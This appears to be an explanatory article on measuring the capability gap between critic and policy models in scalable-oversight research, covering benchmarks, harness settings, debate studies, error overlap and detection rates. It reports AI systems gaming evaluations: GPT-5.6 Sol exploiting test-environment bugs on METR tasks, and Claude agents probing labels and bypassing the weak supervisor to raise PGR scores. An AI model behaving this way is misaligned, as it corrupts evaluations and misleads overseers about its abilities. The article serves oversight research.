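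Arena voters may reward qualities other than ability. Engels and colleagues suspect that some of the outliers in their counting game arose because Arena ratings partly reflect what people like. A voter who can't check a proof or a program has little to judge by besides tone, length and layout.

This flaw is a problem for oversight. If Arena voters miss errors as the contractors in the CriticGPT study did, a policy that writes convincing wrong answers gets a higher rating for them, and part of its lead over the critic comes from being convincing.

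Benchmarks avoid the voters but raise the question of whether a general score measures anything beyond the size of the model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this using Open LLM Leaderboard results on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. The leaderboard is a public ranking of models, and construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns used factor analysis, a method psychologists apply to human test scores, to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together.

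One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Psychologists might call such a factor general ability, but it also rose with the number of parameters, which explained 47% of its variation between models. Kearns concludes that it appears to be a proxy for model scale. If so, reporting that the critic has a lower general score and is also smaller gives less independent evidence of a capability gap than it seems to, because the score partly reflects size.

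Parameter count explained less than half of the factor's variation. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that were good at one task for their size still tended to be good at others. The single dominant factor also depended on the statistical model. When Kearns replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one, like the one Epoch AI uses, the factor split into two of similar weight and a smaller third, with or without an explicit term for size. All three still rose with parameter count. A general score therefore seems to contain a lot of information about size and about other things, including the gains from better training that effective compute, discussed in the previous section, is meant to estimate.

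### Changing scales and tests that run out

An author should subtract one model's score from another's only if both come from the same release of an index, and should give the date of that release. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an ECI built from 41 benchmarks, while *Included benchmarks* lists 59. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results can shift a model's score even if nobody has tested that model again. Epoch AI also says that it may revisit the two models that fix the units. A critic's score from last spring and a policy's score from this autumn may therefore not be on the same scale.

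Tests also run out of hard questions. A recent example is the time horizon, a general score for software work from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same setup.

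The result depended on how METR counted those attempts. Treating them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for the long tasks. Treating them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so any estimate of several days or weeks extrapolates beyond the hardest tasks in the test.

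Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol were the policy and Claude Opus 4.6 the critic. According to Transformer, the two are roughly level by METR's usual method, so the gap is close to zero. If cheating counts as success, the policy's horizon is at least 24 times longer, which is more than four and a half doublings. When Epoch AI launched its index, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points. At that rate, which may no longer hold, counting cheating as success would change the gap by about 23 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

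This measurement is also somewhat circular, because the capability gap is supposed to explain why oversight succeeds or fails, but the policy's measured ability depends partly on how well it was overseen during the test. METR could count a cheating attempt as a failure only if it detected the attempt, and an undetected one would have been scored as a success. The problem gets worse as policies get better at hiding what they did.

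METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task much closer to a critic's work than writing a program that passes its tests.

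## Giving both models equal conditions before testing them

A model's score depends partly on its prompt, its tools and how long it can reason before answering. Elicitation means choosing these conditions so that the model performs as well as it can. If the policy gets more elicitation effort than the critic, the measured gap reflects that difference as well as any difference in ability.

Suppose a team tests both models with a bare prompt and finds that the critic scores 30 points lower than the policy. It then spends a month improving the critic's prompt before running its oversight experiment. The critic that helps the raters is now better than the one the team tested, so the team will report that oversight worked across a wider gap than it did.

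### One model with two scores

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each state of the game, passes the model's moves back to the game and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

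On the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
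| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but changing the harness still shifts the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. An experimenter who called Astra on the Standard harness the critic and Astra on the adapter the policy would therefore measure a large gap between a model and itself. Reasoning effort matters a lot on the Standard harness, where the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, and hardly at all on the adapter.

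In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

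These differences have already distorted a published comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With both on the Standard harness, the gap is about 55 points instead of 92.

A shared, minimal harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, but it may suit one company's models better than another's. Giving each model its developer's recommended settings removes that disadvantage, but differences in engineering then affect the results. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. A team measuring a critic and a policy can do the same, and should tell readers if the two gaps differ much.

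### What to fix or report for each model

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) show how much the smaller choices matter, because both varied the judge's conditions separately. In these studies, the judge of the debate plays the rater's part. The models are old by now, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for current ones.

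Using the same prompt for both models can favour the one it was developed on. Khan and colleagues found that some prompt changes that worked for Claude models didn't work for GPT models. It is fairer to spend the same effort on each model's prompt, using practice questions that are not in the final test.

Worked examples in the prompt can also help one model and hurt another. Khan and colleagues found that four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by about 6 percentage points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with more examples. Giving both models the same four examples would have widened the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues tried up to six examples on their own tasks and found no significant improvement, so the effect of examples needs checking in each experiment.

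The content of fine-tuning examples matters as well as their number. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. When it learned to give only the correct answer, it caught up with Claude 2.1, which had been a better judge before the training. When it also learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning, its accuracy fell. A report that the critic had "some fine-tuning" would not distinguish these two cases. Specialised training in criticism, like CriticGPT's, can change a model far more.

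Kenton and colleagues found that telling judges to reason step by step before answering lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspect that a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning and disregards the better reasoning in the debate.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook because it often appears only in a paper's appendix. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by 4 points and removed about a fifth of the errors. Their debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, or 32 in some trials, and another model chose the most persuasive. If a policy gets 16 attempts with selection and the critic gets one, the measured gap includes the effect of selection.

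Tools need the same care. In a further test of Astra, ARC Prize let the model run its own code, and it built maze solvers, planners and programs to track the state of the game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Even a simple tool can affect results. The debaters in the study by Khan and colleagues could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Without quotations, the judges were less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent evidence.

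Giving a model a reference answer, meaning a correct solution it can consult, changes the task. Kenton and colleagues made a second version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer. They acknowledge that this makes the questions much simpler. A critic with a reference answer may only have to notice that the policy's answer differs from it, in which case its performance is weak evidence of how well it would do on problems nobody has solved.

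### One success in five wordings, or all five

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* that averaging over several prompts can hide which model is better for a given use, even though it may stop one lucky wording from deciding the result. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions without changing their meaning, used other models to check the rewrites, and gave every model they tested the same set of wordings. On a sample of the rewrites, human annotators agreed with the checks 97–98% of the time.

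For one question, let *a* be the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. If it then meets five wordings at random,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵

chance of five successes = *a*⁵

Averaging each chance over all the questions gives two scores, which the researchers call Access@5 and Reliable@5. An example with two invented models shows how much these scores can differ from the average.

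| Invented model | Average score | At least one success in five | Success in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 60% of the questions in every wording, and the others in none | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers every question in 60% of its wordings | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of real models whose average scores differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of these pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5, which requires at least one success in five attempts, and the other was ahead on Reliable@5, which requires all five to succeed. Many of these reversals were small, and both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of school and college questions. Their averages were almost identical, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

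Asking a model the same question five times can't replace rewording the question, because repeated sampling of one prompt makes the model look more dependable than its users will find it. In a smaller experiment with four models on three benchmarks, two answers to different wordings disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording in 11 of 12 cases.

In an oversight experiment, the right score depends on what happens after a failure. If a policy can make five attempts at a program and a test suite picks out one that works, Access@5 describes the policy reasonably well. Reliable@5 is a better description of a critic whose comments go straight into a training signal, because the critic can't retry. Faghih and colleagues measured how well models answer questions, not how well they criticise answers, so the 53% may not carry over to critics.

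Rewording need not require more model runs. On most of the benchmarks studied, testing two wordings on half the questions estimated the average about as precisely as a conventional test with the same number of runs.

### A gap made by hiding the text

Khan and colleagues created the gap between judge and debaters by letting only the debaters read the source text. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test, and concerned science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The researchers say the strong and weak participants in their set-up differ "only in access to information".

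With two possible answers and no story, a model judge was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After reading a debate, it was right 75.6% of the time, and with the story in front of it, 92.5%. The share of the gap that the debate closed is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 62%

The same model could answer nearly every question once it had the text. The experimenters could have closed the rest of the gap by handing over the story, but this can't close the gap when a judge already has all the information and can't follow the reasoning.

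Khan and colleagues found that debate helped a judge that lacked text the debaters could see, but not a judge that was only a less capable model. When GPT-4 debated MMLU questions in front of Claude 2, with no hidden text, the judge did no better than when it answered alone. They suggest that Claude 2 was poor at weighing arguments. A judge with the same information as the debaters can also ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge.

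Kenton and colleagues tested the distinction across nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and in the other six, the judge and the debaters had the same information. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the six tasks with equal information, debate had a small advantage or none over letting the judge answer alone.

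Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap in such experiments should ideally come from several abilities, because future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. Khan and colleagues defend hiding the text as a practical choice that let them use the best available model as the judge and forced it to rely on the debate. Both points are fair, but a result from hidden text is much weaker evidence about overseers who can't understand what the policy has seen than about overseers who haven't seen it.

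*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses the hidden-text design, in which both debaters read the source and the judge sees only the transcript. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, so their judge's disadvantage came partly from the missing text and partly from lower general ability.

Other recent experiments do not hide any information from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. In three of five pairings of models, judges did significantly better with debate than with a single adviser. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges checked far less once a critic joined, and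 debate made no difference.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, with models that rank below it on public leaderboards as judges. The judges also included 507 people without expertise in the topics, which were scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

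The researchers present this as a gap in general capability, but differences in prior knowledge may explain part of the contrast. The people knew little about the topics, so the debaters could give them new facts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already right about 85% of the time, so they had less to learn from a debate.

### Three reasons for a poor check

A critic may miss errors because it cannot recognise them, lacks information it needs, or has not been told what to look for. All three lower its score, but only the first should count towards the capability gap.

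Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly, which show two of the causes. On a set of logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 mistakes came from the judge's faulty logic, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. This looks like a lack of ability, since the judge had all the information it needed. The other 12 mistakes were on general-knowledge questions, and in one of them the judge could not have settled the question without an outside source.

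A model without adequate instructions can easily seem to lack ability. Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that telling AI monitors what to check closed 61% of their apparent shortfall in ability.

An experimenter can separate the causes of a critic's misses by changing one condition at a time. In an invented example, a critic reviews answers about a company's contracts without seeing the contracts and identifies 40 of 100 wrong answers. It identifies 65 when given the contracts, and 80 when also given a list of points to compare. At least 40 of the 60 original misses were therefore not failures of ability. The other 20 may have been, although a better list might help the critic catch some of them.

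A list of points to compare may be useless without the contracts, so it would appear to have no effect if the experimenter tried it first. Testing all four combinations, with and without the list and with and without the contracts, avoids this problem. The test also needs to include correct answers, because a critic with a list of possible flaws may just object more often. The list should be one that a real overseer could write in advance, because a list that names the particular error in each answer gives the critic the solution.

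### When the conditions should differ

Equal conditions work for comparing the two models' ability, but they are wrong for predicting how well the critic will check the policy if the two will have different resources in use. If a company will let its critic run a program's tests and read the whole codebase while the policy writes code without doing either, the experiment should give the critic those tools. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rest on evidence that someone can verify, such as simulations or experimental data, and a critic that can run tests has evidence of this kind.

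The policy can also have information that the critic lacks. For example, a policy that works inside a customer's email account may have read messages that the critic isn't allowed to see. Hiding those messages from the critic in the experiment is realistic, just as hiding the story from the judge would be if real overseers lacked the same kind of access.

In either case, the team should measure the gap twice, once under the conditions of use and once with the same resources for both models. Suppose the policy identifies 60% of wrong programs without running them, and the critic identifies 50% without tools and 85% with a test runner (invented figures again). The critic is the weaker reviewer when neither model has tools, but the test runner makes it the better check. A team that publishes only the 85% hides that the critic's advantage depends on the tool, and would be unprepared if the policy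 later got a test runner too.

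## Comparing how well each model solves the task

A general ability score covers many skills that a given oversight experiment never uses. A more direct comparison gives both models the task under study, under equal conditions, and counts how often each answers correctly. The solving gap is

solving gap = policy's solving accuracy − critic's solving accuracy

For the pair that Jin and colleagues tested on competition mathematics, the solving gap is about 32 percentage points.

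Each model's score on the task is more relevant than a general capability score because it comes from the same kind of items on which the critic will check the policy. It reflects the critic's specialised training, which a general score may miss, and excludes unrelated skills. However, it measures how well the models answer the items, not how well the critic criticises answers.

The solving gap depends on how hard the items are, and the same ten-point gap can mean different things at different accuracy levels. A critic at 89% fails eleven times as often as a policy at 99%, while a critic at 50% fails only a quarter more often than a policy at 60%. Authors should therefore report both accuracies along with the difference.

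### Two critics with the same gap

In this invented example, the policy answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 800 right. Two critics each get 700 right, so the solving gap is 10 percentage points for both. Of the 200 questions the policy gets wrong, the overlapping critic answers 20 correctly and the complementary critic answers 120 correctly.

| Questions (invented figures) | Overlapping critic | Complementary critic |
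|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 680 | 580 |
| Only the policy right | 120 | 220 |
| Only the critic right | 20 | 120 |
| Both models wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Solving gap | 10 points | 10 points |

The solving gap is the number of questions that only the policy gets right minus the number that only the critic gets right, divided by the total. The numerator is 100 for both critics (120 − 20 for one and 220 − 120 for the other), so it doesn't show how large the two groups of questions are.

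For oversight, the questions that matter most are those the policy gets wrong and the critic gets right. These make up 10% of the policy's failures for the overlapping critic and 60% for the complementary critic. But the complementary critic is wrong on 220 questions that the policy gets right, so if it relies on its own answers, it will object to more correct answers than the overlapping critic will.

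### Agreement beyond chance

Error overlap is how often the critic and policy fail on the same items. Unrelated models also share some failures, so the count needs to be compared with a chance baseline. A critic with 70% accuracy whose failures were independent of the policy's would correctly answer about 140 of the 200 items the policy fails. Even the complementary critic answers slightly fewer than that.

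Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which other researchers developed to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If *P* and *C* are the accuracies of the policy and the critic, then

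expected agreement = *P* × *C* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *C*)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The overlapping critic agrees with the policy on 680 + 180 = 860 questions, so its error consistency is (0.86 − 0.62)/0.38, or 0.63. The complementary critic agrees on 660 questions, so its error consistency is 0.11. Zero means the models' errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means the models fail on different questions more often than chance predicts.

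Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the models are accurate. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of items, while two with 50% accuracy agree on 50%, so high raw agreement between strong models is weak evidence that they fail alike. The corrected score can't reach 1 when the models' accuracies differ. Even if the critic solved none of the policy's failures, the score in this example would be only 0.74, so 0.63 is close to the maximum.

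Error consistency also treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. This is a serious flaw when choosing a critic, because a critic that arrives at the policy's own wrong answer will probably approve it, whereas one with a different wrong answer at least has a reason to object. Goel and colleagues' replacement, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probability each model gives to every option. For each question, it calculates how likely the two models are to pick the same option, then corrects for chance as before. CAPA needs a fixed list of options, and measuring overlap between free-text answers remains unsolved. On open-ended tasks, an experimenter can still use error consistency, which only needs each answer to be marked right or wrong.

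When two models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second comparison, on a separate leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

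Suppose that when an invented critic and the policy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that each critic objects whenever its own answer differs from the policy's. The overlapping critic then objects to 92 of the policy's 200 wrong answers, 20 that it can correct and 72 where it gives a different wrong answer. The complementary critic objects to 152, 120 that it can correct and 32 where it gives a different wrong answer. The two critics solve the task equally accurately, but one would flag 46% of the policy's errors and the other 76%.

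### Lenient judges and better students

Goel and colleagues tested whether overlap affects oversight. In one experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen was right 41% of the time on a multiple-choice version and Llama 51%. Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

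Kim and colleagues found that a judge that uses its own answers to mark other models overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts the mistakes they share. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are wrong. A weak checker may therefore underrate a strong policy and still approve some of its errors.

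In another experiment, Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each student on labels from each supervisor across 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35. The accuracy gap therefore accounts for much of the original correlation, but similarity still helps predict the gain. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the smaller gains, since nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

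Their averages also show that the "strong" model can be worse at the task than the "weak" one. Before training, the "strong" students answered 75.1% of the test questions correctly, 4.1 points below the "weak" supervisors, which had already been fine-tuned on the task. After training on correct answers, the students were 7.1 points ahead of the supervisors. Authors who report a solving gap therefore have to say at which stage of training they tested each model.

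### Which models fail alike

A critic from another company can still make the same errors as the policy model. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for shared companies and architectures, which also raise overlap. In their data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have announced no direct relationship between the two models.

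Newer studies found that models' errors overlap strongly in both forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Adding critics and taking a majority vote therefore helps little if the critics share misconceptions.

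Overlap may also depend on whether the models belong to one family. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, August 2026) used a language model to sort the wrong answers of several Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems into types of failure, then ranked the types by frequency for each model. The combined ranking for three small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 1 would mean an identical order. The equivalent figure was 0.88 for Llama, but only 0.43 to 0.46 between the two families.

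This evidence concerns kinds of mistakes, not error overlap as defined here. A small model and a large one may both be prone to careless arithmetic, but the small one may slip on easy questions that the large one gets right. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when the critic is a smaller relative of the policy, because the critic may be weakest at the kinds of reasoning the policy most often gets wrong. Wu and colleagues made use of the similarity by putting critiques of the small models' typical mistakes into the large model's prompt. With these critiques, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 59.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 55.3% with five ordinary worked examples.

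Some failures are common to nearly all models. *Blind Spots* (2026) examined agents that work through a computer's command line and found the same frequent failures in small and frontier models, including repeating steps and checking their work poorly, though small models failed in these ways more often. On other tasks, even models from the same family fail differently. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gave several models identical lists to count. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model was right every time on lists of ten items and 5% of the time on lists of eleven. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a much weaker version of this odd-even pattern, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model tended to count too few. If two models come from the same family, that is a reason to check whether their failures overlap, but it doesn't show that they do.

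A policy can also become harder to check without becoming more like its critic. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check school mathematics solutions from Qwen models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute the rise to the capability gap, since stronger models make subtler errors, and distinguish it from the effect of shared failure modes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. The questions that a larger model still gets wrong are probably harder, so GPT-4o-mini is more likely to fail on them too.

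### Performance gap recovered

Studies in which a weak model trains a strong one often report their result as a share of the solving gap. Burns and colleagues introduced this figure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

All three terms are scores on the same test. The student is the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. The denominator is a solving gap, so PGR measures the fraction of that gap the student closed, not the size of the gap.

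| Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | PGR | PGR if the student scores one point lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63 | 64 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 or 1.00 |
| 60 | 70 | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.30 or 0.37 |

The experiment with the higher PGR gained less than a third as many points as the other. Its PGR is also far more sensitive to noise because its gap is only four points wide. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 63% is about 1.5 points, so chance could easily move the PGR from 0.75 to 0.50 or 1.00.

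As the ceiling approaches the supervisor's score, the ratio can take almost any value. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses PGR to score methods for reading what a model knows from its internal activity, and reports values as low as −7.01 on single datasets. The paper recommends averaging the scores before calculating the ratio. For the two experiments in the table, averaging the scores first gives 6.5/17, or 0.38, while averaging the PGRs gives 0.54 because the experiment with the tiny gap counts as much as the other.

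The ceiling may also be too low. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student could beat the conventional ceiling if it also learned everything only its supervisor knew. For the same students and training, their average scores give a PGR of about 0.46 with the conventional ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

### From 0.97 on chat to nothing measurable in production

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) shows how much PGR depends on the task and the models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using a weak one with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting which chat answer people prefer. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work.

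The researchers then tested the best method on tasks not used in the search. Its PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was not statistically significant.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives this last gain as half a percentage point. The method they tried had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the one that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The method they tried depends on extracting the large model's own preferences, which they suspect they did poorly. Anthropic also cautions that the trial was early and tested only one idea.

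The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated too. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some agents cheated outright. One changed its answer to a single question at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics, an agent ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but the mathematics case exposes a weakness of PGR, which can be high because the student did well even if the supervisor contributed nothing.

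The weak model in this study supplied labels, such as which of two chat answers was better, and the strong model learned from them. Critiques appeared only in one of the human-tuned baselines, where the strong model wrote them to help the weak one judge. The result is therefore poor evidence about weak critics, because a model that learns from thousands of labels can average out some of the random mistakes in them, while a rater who reads one comment on one answer needs that comment to be right.

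## Measuring how well the critic finds the policy's errors

A rater reads the critic's comments and usually never learns how the critic would have answered the question. To test the comments directly, an experimenter collects a set of the policy's answers with ground truth for each, asks the critic to review them all, and calculates two rates:

detection rate = wrong answers the critic calls wrong / all wrong answers

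false-alarm rate = correct answers the critic calls wrong / all correct answers

A critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate each mean little without the other, because a critic can detect every error by objecting to everything and avoid every false alarm by never objecting.

### When most objections are false alarms

Suppose critic A objects to 80% of the policy's wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones, while critic B objects to 50% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy, a common way to combine the two rates, is the average of the share of wrong answers a critic objects to and the share of correct answers it leaves alone. The two critics score almost the same on this measure, with (80 + 70)/2 = 75% for A and (50 + 95)/2 = 72.5% for B.

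| Invented figures | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 72.5% |
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 160 | 100 |
| False alarms, out of 800 correct answers | 240 | 40 |
| Share of objections that are right | 40% | 71% |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms, out of 950 correct answers | 285 | about 48 |
| Share of objections that are right | 12% | 34% |

The last three rows repeat the calculation for a better policy that gets only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong. The critics' own rates are the same as before, but most of their objections are now mistaken. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *w* the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, then

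share of objections that are right = *d* × *w* / (*d* × *w* + *f* × (1 − *w*))

Policies usually improve during training, so a critic's objections become less likely to be right, even if it still objects to the same share of wrong answers and the same share of right ones. Test sets can hide this because many contain about as many wrong answers as right ones. On such a set, 73% of A's objections would be right, six times the share a rater would see with the better policy.

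How much the false alarms matter depends on the rater. In the first case, a careful rater who checks every objection finds 60 more errors with A than with B, but has to read 260 more objections. A trusting rater believes every objection and accepts every answer the critic doesn't object to. This rater misjudges 280 answers with A (40 missed errors and 240 correct answers marked down), 140 with B and 200 with no critic. When the policy makes only 50 errors, the trusting rater misjudges 295 answers with A, about 73 with B and 50 with no critic, so even B makes this rater less accurate.

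A and B could also be the same critic at two settings. Many critics can give a probability that an answer is flawed, and the experimenter chooses how high that probability must be to count as an objection. The fairest comparison is between the critics' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. If A gives only yes or no, the experimenter can reduce its false-alarm rate to 5% only by discarding five in every six objections at random. A then catches 13% of errors, compared with B's 50%. This may underestimate A, which might be able to identify its more doubtful objections.

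### Two formulas called F1

Many papers report a single F1 score for criticism, but not all calculate it in the same way. An F1 score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of its two parts is low. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) combines the detection rate with the share of objections that are right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) combines the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. With 200 wrong answers, the first formula gives A 0.53 and B 0.59, and the second gives A 0.75 and B 0.66, so the choice of formula decides which critic is ahead.

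Lin and colleagues' formula also favours critics that object a lot. About 52% of the answers in their benchmark are wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would score about 68. Random guessing, their baseline, scores 50.8. Of the 15 general-purpose models they tested with worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored above 68. A critic can also score low because it rarely objects. When Lin and colleagues asked Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, to analyse each answer before giving a verdict, it called only 4.8% of the answers wrong.

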